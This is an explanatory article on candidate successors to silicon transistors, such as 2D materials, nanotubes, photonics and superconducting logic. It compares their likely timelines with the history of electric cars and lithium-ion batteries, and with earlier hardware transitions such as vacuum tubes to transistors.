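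The contacts were the hardest part. An energy barrier impedes electrons where metal touches a 2D sheet. In silicon, engineers lower this barrier by firing impurity atoms into the material, but that would destroy a sheet three atoms thick. Laboratories usually make the contacts large instead, which takes up the space saved by making the transistor small. The imec team laid down tungsten contacts first and placed the sheet on top, reversing the usual order. In one of their devices, the contact was only 19 nanometres long.

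According to Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer* (2026), before this result can reach production, engineers need a clean way to transfer the sheets onto wafers at factory speed, better contacts, a controllable way of adding impurities and long-term reliability data. ETN's *Ruotsalaistutkijat kavensivat transistorikanavan 25 nanometriin* reports that another group, at Stanford and Chalmers, found that channels only 25 nanometres wide work as well as much wider ones, although many had feared that damage at the edges would spoil them. A study from November 2026 describes a cleaner insulating layer under the gate, but Kiến Thức's *Vật liệu bán dẫn hai chiều dùng cho transistor xếp chồng* notes that the work has only reached test circuits.

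Trakarnvanich and colleagues think even a perfected 2D transistor is unlikely to be faster than silicon in the fastest processors in the foreseeable future, because the top speed of electrons in these sheets is no higher than in silicon. They see the main advantages in gates shorter than about 5 nanometres and in extra layers of transistors built on top of finished silicon chips. In one simulation they cite, stacked 2D transistors were ten times as dense as silicon nanosheet transistors. But the silicon transistors in that comparison were not stacked, so a silicon CFET would also provide part of the gain.

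### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. It can serve as the channel between the source and drain of an otherwise ordinary transistor. Electrons travel along the nanotube with very little scattering, so the transistor could switch quickly at a low voltage.

*Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau and colleagues, 2019) describes a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, over twice as many as RV32-WUJI has. The nanotube processor ran a program that printed a greeting. Transistor counts in nanotube chips have not grown quickly since. *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip for AI arithmetic with about 3,000 transistors.

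The main difficulty is purity. About a third of nanotubes normally grow as metallic tubes, which conduct like wires and never switch off. Purification can remove nearly all of them, but Hills and colleagues estimated that a large chip would need tubes that were 99.999999 per cent pure. They found that some combinations of logic gates tolerate metallic tubes much better than others, and that avoiding the sensitive combinations lowered the requirement to 99.99 per cent. Manufacturers would also have to lay the tubes parallel and evenly spaced across a whole wafer. In 2020 the group made nanotube transistors in two commercial silicon facilities, so existing factories can produce them.

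### Light

A photonic processor multiplies numbers by dimming light. One number sets the brightness of a beam, and a second sets the fraction of the light that a component lets through, so the brightness of the light that comes out represents their product. A detector that collects several beams adds the products. Most of the computation in a neural network consists of such multiplications and additions.

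The best demonstration is a photonic processor from the American company Lightmatter, which Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*. It ran standard image and language models with nearly the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit chips. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100.

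So the photonic prototype was less efficient than a silicon chip from three years earlier, even though the light itself needed little energy. Most of the power goes into electronics, which handle memory and the steps of a neural network other than simple multiplication, so circuits must keep converting numbers into light and back. Lightmatter's package contains about 50 billion transistors. Optical components can't shrink much because the light's wavelength inside silicon is over 400 nanometres, about nine times the spacing between gates at N2. Photonics therefore looks more like an addition to silicon chips than a successor. Its strongest use is carrying data between chips, where it competes with copper wires rather than transistors.

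### Superconducting circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Superconducting logic uses Josephson junctions, each made of two pieces of such metal with a very thin barrier between them. A small current crosses the barrier without any voltage. When the current exceeds a critical value, the junction emits a pulse a few trillionths of a second long. A pulse represents 1, and its absence represents 0.

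The energy of a pulse is roughly the critical current times a constant of nature called the flux quantum. With a typical current of 0.1 milliamps,

10⁻⁴ × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

This is within the range Ho and colleagues allow for the best possible silicon switch, but it leaves out cooling. The circuits work at about 4.2 kelvin. Even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs (300 − 4.2)/4.2, or about 70, joules of work to remove one joule of heat, and real ones need several hundred to a thousand. With cooling included, each switch uses around 10⁻¹⁶ joules, a hundred times the top of Ho and colleagues' range. Superconducting wires partly make up for this, since they lose almost no energy.

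Superconducting junction circuits that switch more gradually use less energy. *MANA* (Ayala, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) describes a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions, each using about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. That is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, which is possible because the processor is cooled and the limit falls with temperature. The team estimated that, even with cooling included, the technology would be 80 times as energy-efficient as silicon transistors of the 7-nanometre node. They ran the arithmetic parts at up to 2.5 gigahertz, but the whole processor only at low speed.

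Size is a serious problem for superconducting circuits, which store each pulse in a loop of wire. The loop's inductance times its current has to be about one flux quantum. At 0.1 milliamps, that takes tens of micrometres of ordinary wire, far more room than a transistor needs. Special materials can shorten the loop, but nobody has yet made superconducting memory nearly as dense as silicon memory. Snowcap Compute, a start-up developing superconducting chips, said in June 2025 that it hoped to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026.

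### Reversible and quantum computing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, which ordinary logic does constantly. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the information about which pair it was is lost. A reversible gate keeps that information. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes two inputs through unchanged and flips a third only if the first two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the inputs can be recovered from the outputs.

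A long calculation fills memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that reversible computing is meant to save. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can avoid this by copying the final answer and then running the calculation backwards, which returns the memory that held the intermediate results to its starting state.

Real circuits use far more energy than the Landauer limit, so most of the practical saving comes from charging wires and gates slowly. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V in the usual abrupt way wastes ½CV². If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time T, through a resistance R, the waste is about

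(RC/T) × CV².

With T at 20 times RC, the circuit wastes a tenth as much energy. It can also recover the energy it stored instead of discarding it at the next step. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that recovered part of the energy this way.

Reversible circuits save energy by running more slowly. If a circuit runs ten times more slowly, doing the same work takes ten copies, plus extra transistors for the reversible gates. An H100 costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses in five years, so the extra hardware would currently cost more than the energy it saved. Reversible circuits would make more sense if transistors got cheap and heat was what stopped chipmakers from stacking more of them. Leakage limits the energy savings, because a slower circuit leaks for longer during each operation.

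Quantum computers also use reversible gates, but they are not faster versions of ordinary computers. Their bits can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and a quantum program has to make the wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to get a very large speedup this way for only a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. The fastest possible quantum program for searching through N possibilities takes about √N steps.

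That is a large saving in steps, but each step is slow. Suppose an error-corrected quantum operation takes 10 microseconds, while an AI chip checks 10¹⁵ possibilities per second. The quantum computer would then be faster than one AI chip only on searches that take it more than about 28 hours. Against a thousand chips, that threshold rises to about three years. Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, and add that quantum computers are poorly suited to problems with large amounts of data. No known quantum algorithm would usefully speed up a word processor or a language model.

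### Which successors could use existing factories

A successor that fits into silicon factories can first be used in just one part of a silicon chip. imec plans to start with 2D transistors in power switches on the back of the wafer, where there is more room and speed matters less. Engineers could then learn to make them on chips that customers are already buying. Transferring the sheets of 2D material takes only about 300°C, so it wouldn't damage silicon transistors already in place. Nanotubes could also be added without damaging them, and software written for silicon would run on either kind of chip.

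Reversible circuits can use ordinary silicon transistors, but they need new designs and design software. Superconducting computers need much more. Even if a silicon factory can make the chips, engineers still have to develop suitable memory and design tools, and customers have to install refrigeration. All of these have to improve together before the first large sales, while silicon keeps getting better.

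This affects the development time L in the earlier formula, S + L − E. For a new channel, L is mostly the time needed to learn a few manufacturing steps, but for a new industry it also includes the time needed to build up suppliers, tools and customers. Companies are unlikely to pay for that buildup until silicon has clearly stalled, so the start date S would be close to the end date E, and the gap could be nearly as long as L.

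Developing 2D transistors is slow even if they fit into existing factories. They still lack a standard mathematical model that chip designers can use. Trakarnvanich and colleagues note that gallium nitride and silicon carbide took about two decades to go from the first devices to design kits that a factory's customers could use. The first single-layer molybdenum disulfide transistor dates from 2011, so the same interval would end around 2031. The roadmaps' dates for high-performance chips are later, 2034 for the IRDS and about 2041 for imec.

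Some companies are more optimistic. In July 2026 the Shanghai start-up Yuanjiwei opened what it called the first pilot line for 2D chips on 8-inch wafers. Jiang (2026) reports in *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* that the company hopes to match 5-nanometre silicon by 2029 without EUV machines, which American export controls keep out of China. Its target for the end of 2026 is only a process comparable to 90-nanometre silicon, according to TrendForce's *China’s Yuanjiwei Eyes 5nm-Equivalent Chips Without EUV by 2029* (2026). It would then have about three years to advance from the equivalent of 90 nanometres to that of 5, which took silicon manufacturers more than fifteen years.

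### New ways of printing

X-ray machines and free-electron lasers would print silicon chips more finely or more cheaply. If they succeed, they will postpone the end of shrinking rather than replace silicon.

Today's EUV machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. A free-electron laser sends electrons at nearly the speed of light through a row of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons sway from side to side and give off light, whose wavelength falls with the square of the electrons' energy. One accelerator could supply several lithography machines with much brighter light, which would help deliver the higher doses that finer features need. But an accelerator is large, and a breakdown would stop every machine connected to it. In December 2025 the American government agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that is developing such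 a source.

A free-electron laser could also produce shorter wavelengths. At 6.7 nanometres, a machine with High-NA optics and today's k₁ of about 0.32 would print a half-pitch of roughly 4 nanometres instead of 8. But each photon would carry twice the energy, so the same dose would contain half as many photons and be noisier. The machine would also need new mirrors and resists.

Another start-up, Substrate, announced in October 2025 that it had used X-rays from a particle accelerator to print features as fine as those of High-NA machines. It plans to make chips itself instead of selling the machines. X-ray lithography has failed commercially before, and a few fine patterns don't show that a machine can align dozens of layers or expose wafers fast enough to pay for itself. As with High-NA, better printing would help wires more than transistors.

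### Yield, cost and date

RV32-WUJI shows that 2D transistors can run a standard processor's instructions, and the imec wafers show that both types of transistor can work at a modern gate spacing. These prototypes prove that the physics works, but not that anyone can make billions of the transistors at a reasonable price.

In RV32-WUJI, 99.92 per cent of the transistors worked. If failures were independent, 40 per cent of circuits with 1,152 transistors would work (0.9992¹¹⁵²). But only 7 per cent of the registers the team built at that size worked, according to Semiconductor Today. Transistor failures alone don't explain the losses, which the team attributes to its cleanroom and tools. Imec reported that 94 per cent of its much smaller transistors worked. At that rate, about half of circuits with just 11 transistors would work.

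For half of all chips with 80 billion transistors to have no faulty ones, no more than one transistor in 115 billion could fail. That is about one 90-millionth of RV32-WUJI's failure rate. Real chips can switch off some faulty parts, so they can tolerate a higher failure rate, but nowhere near 90 million times higher. A test of a few thousand transistors can't measure such a low rate.

Prototypes also provide little evidence about cost. Zhang and Li (2025) report in *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor on two-dimensional semiconductor platform* that the RV32-WUJI team fitted 24 chips on a 4-inch sapphire wafer. The price of a laboratory wafer, however, is a poor guide to the price of one mass-produced in a factory. Nor do prototypes show when a successor to silicon will be ready. Earlier in 2026, Yuanjiwei planned to reach its equivalent of 5-nanometre silicon in 2028, according to World Journal's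 *彎道超車…中企原集微科技喊5年拚出「1奈米」製程*, but by July the company had moved the target to 2029.

Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose tests that would be more informative than another record. The tests include making a wafer with at least 10,000 working 2D transistors under 100 nanometres long, at a yield above 95 per cent, and building a 2D processor that runs faster than 10 megahertz, over 200 times the speed of Magic-1000. If the field misses any of its milestones by the 2030s, they write, its problems are probably more fundamental than researchers now expect.

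## The electric car and the lithium-ion battery

The electric car is the main historical example used to argue that a successor to silicon would take decades to arrive. In the usual account, electric cars were popular around 1900, lost to petrol cars because their batteries were poor, and stagnated for a century until the lithium-ion battery arrived. Most of this is true, but the delay had causes that may not apply to chips.

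### From the 1900 census to a quarter of new cars

In 1900 it was unclear which kind of car would dominate. American manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars (38 per cent of production) and 936 petrol cars (22 per cent), according to census figures from the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the American central bank. Electric cars were quiet and easy to start, while petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and drivers had to start them with a hand crank that could break bones if the engine backfired.

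By 1914 electric cars had lost nearly all of their market share. IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025) attributes this to the appeal of touring, to Ford's cheap mass production and to better petrol cars, especially the self-starter, an electric motor that replaced the hand crank. Refuelling time also mattered, because filling a tank took about five minutes while charging a battery took several hours, as the curator Matthew Churchward explains in Museums Victoria's *The electric vehicle future was promised decades ago, what happened?*.

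A few companies kept trying to build electric vehicles. The Conversation lists several American models from the decades after the Second World War, including the Henney Kilowatt of 1959 and the Citicar of 1974. After the oil crisis of 1973, the British company Lucas Industries converted about 200 vans to electric power. Lucas promised that by the mid-1980s such vans would cost less to own and run than conventional ones. The converted vans could travel only 100 kilometres on a charge and cost more than petrol vans.

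In 1990 California tried to force the switch to electric cars by requiring large carmakers to sell a quota of zero-emission vehicles. General Motors built an electric car, the EV1, but by 2004 it was recalling and destroying every one, according to *Cold War computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power* (Eisler, 2016). The company's executives had convinced themselves and the regulators that future cars would run on fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen.

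The Tesla Roadster followed in 2008, with a battery pack built from ordinary lithium-ion cells for consumer electronics. Nissan had already used such cells in the Prairie Joy of 1997 and the Altra of 1998, according to the International Energy Agency's annual survey, *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). Eisler and Museums Victoria, however, both call the Roadster the first electric car to use them. Nissan's Leaf, introduced in 2010, was the first electric car to sell more than 100,000 units.

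The IEA reports that electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, made up 25 per cent of new cars sold worldwide in 2025. Its *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) forecasts 29 per cent for 2026, still below the American share in 1900. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (2026) cites figures from the research firm BloombergNEF that put the average cost of an electric vehicle battery pack at $104 per kilowatt-hour in 2026. The average across all uses was $117. EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) puts that 92 per cent below the 2010 price after inflation.

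### What a 400-kilometre battery weighs

A modern electric car uses roughly 17.5 kilowatt-hours to travel 100 kilometres, so a range of 400 kilometres requires about 70 kilowatt-hours. This is close to the average battery capacity of new battery-electric cars in the European Union, according to the IEA. The battery's weight depends on how much energy it stores per kilogram.

In the 1990s the best lead-acid batteries for electric cars stored 30 to 40 watt-hours per kilogram, and nickel-metal hydride batteries up to 80, Eisler reports. A figure for lithium-ion follows from measurements in Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*. In the early 2010s, a standard cylindrical cell had room for 3.1 ampere-hours of charge, of which about 95 per cent was usable. At a typical 3.6 volts, that gives

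3.1 × 0.95 × 3.6 ≈ 10.6 watt-hours.

Such a cell weighs about 46 grams, so a kilogram of cells stores about 230 watt-hours. A cell from the late 1990s could hold 1.7 ampere-hours, of which 84 per cent was usable. It weighed slightly less and stored about 120 watt-hours per kilogram.

| Battery | Watt-hours per kilogram | Weight for 400 km |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid, 1990s | 30–40 | 1,750–2,330 kg |
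| Nickel-metal hydride, 1990s | up to 80 | at least 875 kg |
| Lithium-ion cells, late 1990s | about 120 | about 580 kg |
| Lithium-ion cells, early 2010s | about 230 | about 300 kg |

The lithium-ion weights are for bare cells, and the casing, wiring and cooling of a complete pack add perhaps a third or more. But the lead-acid weight is also too low, because a heavier car needs more energy to move. Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, found that making a petrol car 10 per cent lighter raises its fuel economy by about 4 per cent. Suppose the same relationship holds for an electric car that weighs 1,600 kilograms, including 300 kilograms of lithium-ion cells. With lead-acid instead, the car would need about three tonnes of battery, because much of the stored energy would go into carrying the battery itself. (Electric cars recover some energy when they brake, so the true figure is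 probably lower.)

A kilogram of petrol holds about 13,000 watt-hours of heat, and an engine turns roughly a quarter of that, or about 3,200 watt-hours, into motion. That is some 90 times as much energy as a kilogram of lead-acid batteries provides and 14 times as much as a kilogram of lithium-ion cells does. Lithium-ion batteries became light enough for an ordinary car to carry a useful amount of energy, though they never matched petrol.

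### Whether there was a plateau

Car batteries did reach a plateau. The lead-acid battery dates from 1859 and the nickel-cadmium battery from 1899, and manufacturers kept to these two for most of the twentieth century. Electric cars of the 1910s had an average range of about 145 kilometres, according to the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen in *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* (Scientific American). The Lucas van of the 1970s had a range of 100 kilometres. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Lucas was a van and could reach 80 kilometres per hour, but it shows little sign of progress over sixty years.

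One reason for the plateau is that few people were trying to improve batteries. Once petrol cars had won, carmakers needed batteries only to start engines and power lights, and cheap lead-acid batteries did that well enough. Eisler's *Materials Research, Super Batteries, and the Technopolitics of Electric Automobility* recounts how civilian battery research in the United States then stagnated for decades. American government agencies did pay for better batteries for specialised uses. The lunar rover of 1971, for instance, ran on silver-oxide batteries, although these were not rechargeable. The plateau therefore reflects what companies chose to develop for cars as well as the limits of chemistry.

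Early electric cars had been improving. The historian David Kirsch, quoted by the energy-policy blog MasterResource, writes that small changes "dramatically improved the capabilities of the typical electric vehicle". They still fell behind because petrol cars were getting better too.

Petrol cars went on improving long after they had won, though the official fuel-economy figures hid much of it. Between 1980 and 2006, the fuel economy of new American vehicles rose by only 15 per cent. Over the same period, the average car model on sale became 14 per cent heavier and more than twice as powerful. Knittel wanted to know how far fuel economy could have risen if weight and power had stayed the same. He collected data on nearly every model sold in the United States, more than 14,000 observations for cars alone, and fitted an equation of this form:

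log(miles per gallon) = T − 0.42 × log(weight) − 0.26 × log(horsepower) − 0.05 × log(torque) + other features

The three numbers measure how much fuel economy a buyer gives up for a heavier or more powerful car. T has a separate value for each year, so its rise measures how much further cars of the same weight and power could travel on a gallon. If weight and power had stayed the same, fuel economy would have improved by nearly 60 per cent, or about 1.8 per cent a year. Most of this progress went into making cars larger and more powerful, as buyers chose those over fuel economy.

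Many inventions contributed. Engineers replaced carburettors with fuel injection, added valves and gears, and improved tyres and aerodynamics. Progress was fastest in the early 1980s, when petrol was expensive and fuel-economy standards were tightening. Knittel estimates that T rose by about 2.7 per cent a year up to 1990 and 1.5 per cent a year afterwards. T would also rise if carmakers spent more on each engine, but Knittel's checks suggest this effect was small. His data start in 1980, so they cover only the last part of the electric car's long absence.

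Drivers therefore saw cars improve during a century in which car batteries barely did. The equivalent in computing would be for one kind of chip to stop improving while a better kind kept improving, which is much milder than the stall the argument predicts.

### Whether one invention ended it

A battery delivers electricity when ions (charged atoms) move from one electrode to the other through the electrolyte, while electrons travel through an outside circuit and do useful work. The energy it stores is the charge multiplied by the voltage. Water starts to break down at 1.23 volts, which limits batteries with a water-based electrolyte to low voltages.

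The lithium-ion battery grew out of several attempts to get around such limits. In 1966 and 1967, Joseph Kummer and Neill Weber at Ford developed a sodium-sulphur battery in which ions passed through a solid ceramic. It ran at 350°C and could catch fire if its molten contents leaked, so Ford made no plans to sell it. But the battery helped interest chemists in storing ions inside solids.

After the 1973 oil embargo, Exxon had to consider that carmakers might turn to electricity. In 1976 its chemist Stanley Whittingham demonstrated a battery with one electrode made of titanium disulphide, a layered solid that lithium ions could enter and leave without breaking it apart. Lithium-ion batteries still work this way. But the other electrode was lithium metal. When he recharged the battery repeatedly, the lithium settled unevenly and grew into branches that could reach the opposite electrode, short-circuit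 the battery and set the electrolyte on fire.

John Goodenough, then at Oxford, looked for a material that would give a higher voltage. With the physicist Koichi Mizushima and others, he found that cobalt oxide gave 4 volts, while the sulphide could not give much more than 2.5, so the same charge carried about 60 per cent more energy. Battery manufacturers were not interested, because they had no safe electrode to pair with it. Goodenough, who was short of money, patented the material through a British government laboratory and gave up all his rights.

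Akira Yoshino and the Japanese company Asahi Kasei did much to develop the missing part, a carbon electrode that stores lithium ions between its layers, so the battery needs no lithium metal. Sony began combining the carbon and cobalt oxide electrodes in 1985 and put the battery on sale in 1991.

Lithium-ion batteries made the modern electric car possible, but they were not a single breakthrough. They took at least three inventions over fifteen years, and most of today's electric cars don't use Sony's chemistry. More than 55 per cent of the electric-vehicle batteries deployed in 2025 used lithium iron phosphate electrodes, according to the IEA. That material contains no cobalt, and Goodenough and a doctoral student recognised its promise in the early 1990s. Batteries had also begun improving again before lithium-ion reached cars, with nickel-metal hydride storing about twice as much energy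 per kilogram as lead-acid.

Early lithium-ion cells were also far too expensive for cars. They cost an average of $2,140 per kilowatt-hour between 1995 and 2000, in 2018 dollars. At that price, the cells for a car with a 400-kilometre range would have cost about $150,000. Between 2010 and 2015, the average was about $260 per kilowatt-hour, or $18,000 for the same car.

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 sets of price data and found that cells had become about 97 per cent cheaper since 1991. The price fell by an average of 13 per cent a year, or by about 20 per cent each time the cumulative size of the market doubled. At 20 per cent per doubling, a fall of 97 per cent takes about 16 doublings. The fall would have been hard to predict, since extrapolating from the data in earlier studies gives dates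 between 2009 and 2027 for cells to reach $75 per kilowatt-hour.

Such trends do not show why the price fell, because time, sales and research all increased together. Ziegler and colleagues therefore wrote an equation for the cost of a cell, with terms such as the price of each material, the thickness of each foil and the size of the factory. They used it to work out how much each change between the late 1990s and the early 2010s had contributed to the fall. For example, if a cell of the same size stores twice as much energy, the cost of its metal can per kilowatt-hour halves.

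By their estimate, the cost fell from $810 to $210 per kilowatt-hour. Denser storage of charge accounted for 38 per cent of the fall, cheaper materials for the positive electrode for 18 per cent, and lower non-material costs, partly from larger factories, for 14 per cent. They attribute most of the fall to research and development, especially in chemistry and materials science. Data from the 1990s are sparse, and the $810 estimate is far below the average price at the time, so the study explains the later decline better than the earlier one.

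MIT's *Reasons behind lithium ion batteries rapid cost decline* reports that research was still the largest source of savings after the batteries went on sale, although some analysts had expected it to matter less by then. Research thus continued to improve the battery long after its introduction in 1991.

### Who paid for the early development

Lithium-ion batteries were cheap enough for portable electronics long before they were cheap enough for cars. At $2,140 per kilowatt-hour, the cells for a 50-watt-hour laptop battery cost $107. Sony's battery replaced nickel-cadmium in consumer electronics during the 1990s and 2000s, and those sales funded further improvement. Churchward of Museums Victoria says electric cars had to wait until the technology had been developed through its use in laptops and phones.

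Interest in batteries for cars rose and fell with the price of oil, and most carmakers gave up on them when oil became cheap again in the 1980s. But South Africa's state laboratories worked on batteries for electric vehicles from 1977 until 1993, because a trade embargo over apartheid threatened the country's fuel supply.

Carmakers did spend money later. From 1993 the American government and car industry together committed about $1 billion a year to a programme for advanced cars. Its lithium nickel oxide batteries became unstable as they aged and sometimes burned, and by 1998 fuel cells had become the government's main priority. But research on stabilising the nickel material continued and influenced the battery that Panasonic later made for Tesla's Model S. Car research therefore contributed to the technology, but electronics had already created an industry to use the results.

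### Whether the battery was the only obstacle

Many electrochemists think energy density was decisive. They argue that electric cars lost because lead-acid batteries gave them too little range, and returned once a century of work had raised the energy per kilogram about tenfold. The weights calculated above support this, because no subsidy or charging network could have made a two-tonne battery practical in a family car.

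However, not every car needs to travel 400 kilometres. Taalbi and Nielsen used data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942 to study why manufacturers chose petrol. They found that electric cars were more expensive than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. They identified electricity supply as the main obstacle, because it confined makers of electric cars to urban areas. Most American households still had a poor electricity supply or none in the early 1930s. By the time the government brought electricity to the countryside, the car industry had been committed to petrol for two decades.

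They then simulated a world in which electricity grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, and found that electric cars would have been the more common choice, especially in large cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), a commentary on the study, puts their possible market share at 68 to 79 per cent if grids had spread 20 years earlier. The simulation assumes that manufacturers would have responded to early electricity as they responded to the supply they actually had. It is good evidence that electricity mattered, but much weaker evidence for a figure as exact as 68 per cent.

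Taalbi and Nielsen think the most likely result would have been a mixed system, with electric cars in cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. Kirsch had already proposed something similar, according to UBC Press's summary of his book *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*. He examined how little support some power companies gave electric cars, even though they might have profited from them, and why the idea of different vehicles for different jobs died out.

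Electricity supply cannot explain why petrol cars dominated for the whole century. Nearly every American home had electricity by the 1970s, yet the Citicar and the Lucas van still failed to displace petrol cars, which by then also had the advantage of decades of mass production and a network of filling stations. The study of early electricity is therefore most convincing about the years before 1920, while the electrochemists' explanation is stronger for the years after 1950.

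Kirsch also suspected that carmakers used the promise of a "super battery" to put off selling the electric cars they could already make. California's experience partly fits this. Its 1990 rule did not specify a technology, so carmakers argued for fuel cells, which they knew were years away from working in cars. The regulators accepted fuel-cell cars as zero-emission vehicles and postponed the deadlines. Meanwhile, Toyota used nickel-metal hydride batteries in the Prius, a hybrid that needed only a small battery because it also had a petrol engine. By 2016 Toyota had sold millions of hybrids, almost all with those batteries, while American companies had spent years pursuing something better.

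Recent sales also depend on more than the battery. Carmakers everywhere can buy lithium-ion cells, yet the IEA expects electric cars to make up more than 60 per cent of sales in China in 2026, about twice the world average. It attributes China's lead to decades of industrial policy, innovation and scale, and estimates that production costs are about 35 per cent lower there than in advanced economies. The average battery pack costs $88 per kilowatt-hour in China and $145 in North America, where tariffs and a shift to local production raised prices in 2026, according to Kothari. Because policy has changed battery prices, its effect on sales cannot be cleanly separated from that of battery chemistry.

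### What carries over to chips

Drivers who wanted more range could buy petrol cars instead of electric ones, which left battery researchers with few customers. Buyers who want faster chips have no better alternative to silicon, so a company that developed one could sell it at once to a very large industry. That prospect should sustain funding for research on successors to silicon.

Silicon's lack of a rival also makes a stall more serious. Poor batteries did not stop cars from improving, because carmakers used petrol engines instead. If silicon stopped improving before a successor was ready, computing would have to rely on better designs, packaging and software.

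Silicon is more like the petrol engine than the battery, because it is the established technology, with the factories and the customers. Atom-thin materials and carbon nanotubes are in the battery's position. For most of the century, batteries had to compete with petrol cars that got better every year. If silicon stops improving, its successors should find it easier to catch up.

Lithium-ion batteries also show that a new technology needs early customers who will pay a high price for small quantities. imec's plan to use 2D transistors first in power switches might provide some. Political pressure can help too. The embargo kept South African battery research going when oil was cheap elsewhere, and export controls on EUV machines now give Chinese companies a reason to develop 2D chips.

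Record laboratory results have misled people about batteries, as they can about transistors. The South African chemist Johan Coetzer complained in 1986 that researchers often judged batteries only by energy and power, even though many were too expensive or unsafe to use. Eisler believes this habit repeatedly led people to expect too much from new batteries.

We can count 1914 as the year electric cars lost, 1976 as the start of work on lithium-ion, and 2010, when Nissan introduced the Leaf, as the year they returned. The earlier formula, S + L − E, then gives a wait of 1976 + 34 − 1914, or 96 years. Almost two-thirds of that wait, 62 years, passed before work on the eventual solution began, and development took the other 34.

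Work on silicon's successors has already begun. If 2D transistors also took 34 years from the first single-layer device in 2011, they would arrive in 2045. That is four years later than imec's forecast and about 14 years after imec expects the distance between gates to level off. CFETs could fill part of that gap. The 34-year figure comes from a single technology and includes the 1980s, when cheap oil gave carmakers little reason to want a better battery.

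## Earlier plateaus in computing hardware

The electric car is a single case from another industry. Within computing, at least four technologies have reached a physical limit when engineers already knew of a possible replacement. The replacements took 6 to 33 years to go from first demonstration to mass production. Progress hardly paused in three of these cases, but hard disks improved much more slowly for over a decade.

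| Technology at its limit | Replacement | First demonstration | Mass production | Progress in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes | Transistors | 1947 | mid-1950s | Computing got cheaper about as fast as before |
| Lithography with 193 nm light | EUV | 1986 | 2019 | Density kept rising, but wafers cost more |
| Flat flash memory | Stacked flash memory | 2007 | 2013 | Capacity kept rising |
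| Ordinary hard disks | Heat-assisted recording | 2002 | 2024 | Density growth fell from about 40 to about 10 per cent a year |

### From vacuum tubes to transistors

A vacuum tube is a glass bulb with no air in it. A heated wire inside gives off electrons, and the voltage on a metal grid controls how many of them reach a plate on the other side. Tubes switch much faster than mechanical switches, but the heater uses power all the time and eventually burns out. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, had about 18,000 tubes and drew about 150 kilowatts, and a tube failed roughly every two days. A computer with a little over 50 times as many of these tubes would have used 8 megawatts and broken down about once an hour.

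Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor in 1947, a year after ENIAC was completed, so the replacement for vacuum tubes existed before tube computers neared their limit. To tell whether progress paused during the change from tubes to transistors, we need a measure that covers both kinds of machine. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand arithmetic to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Cost includes the price of the machine, spread over its life, and the cost of running it.

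No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus used addition times for the oldest devices and programs such as word processing and chess for the newest, and linked the results into one index. As a check, a colleague timed a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the index.

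Nordhaus then estimated how fast the cost of computing fell in each decade after 1945. These are the results, converted from logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages.

| Period | Typical technology | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Mechanical and electromechanical calculators | under 1% | about a century |
| 1945–55 | Vacuum tubes | 36% | 1.5 years |
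| 1955–65 | Tubes, then transistors | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–75 | Transistors and integrated circuits | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–85 | Integrated circuits and microprocessors | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–95 | Microprocessors | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 46% | 1.1 years |

Transistors entered computers between 1953 and 1956, and the last tube machine in the data dates from 1961. The estimated rate of improvement barely changed over those years, but the estimate is imprecise enough that progress could have slowed by a third or more. A ten-year average would also hide a pause of a year or two, though a long halt would not fit these data.

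Computing improved more slowly from 1975 to 1985 than in any other decade after the Second World War, and Nordhaus could not explain why. No device was near a physical limit at the time, and the density of silicon chips was rising quickly.

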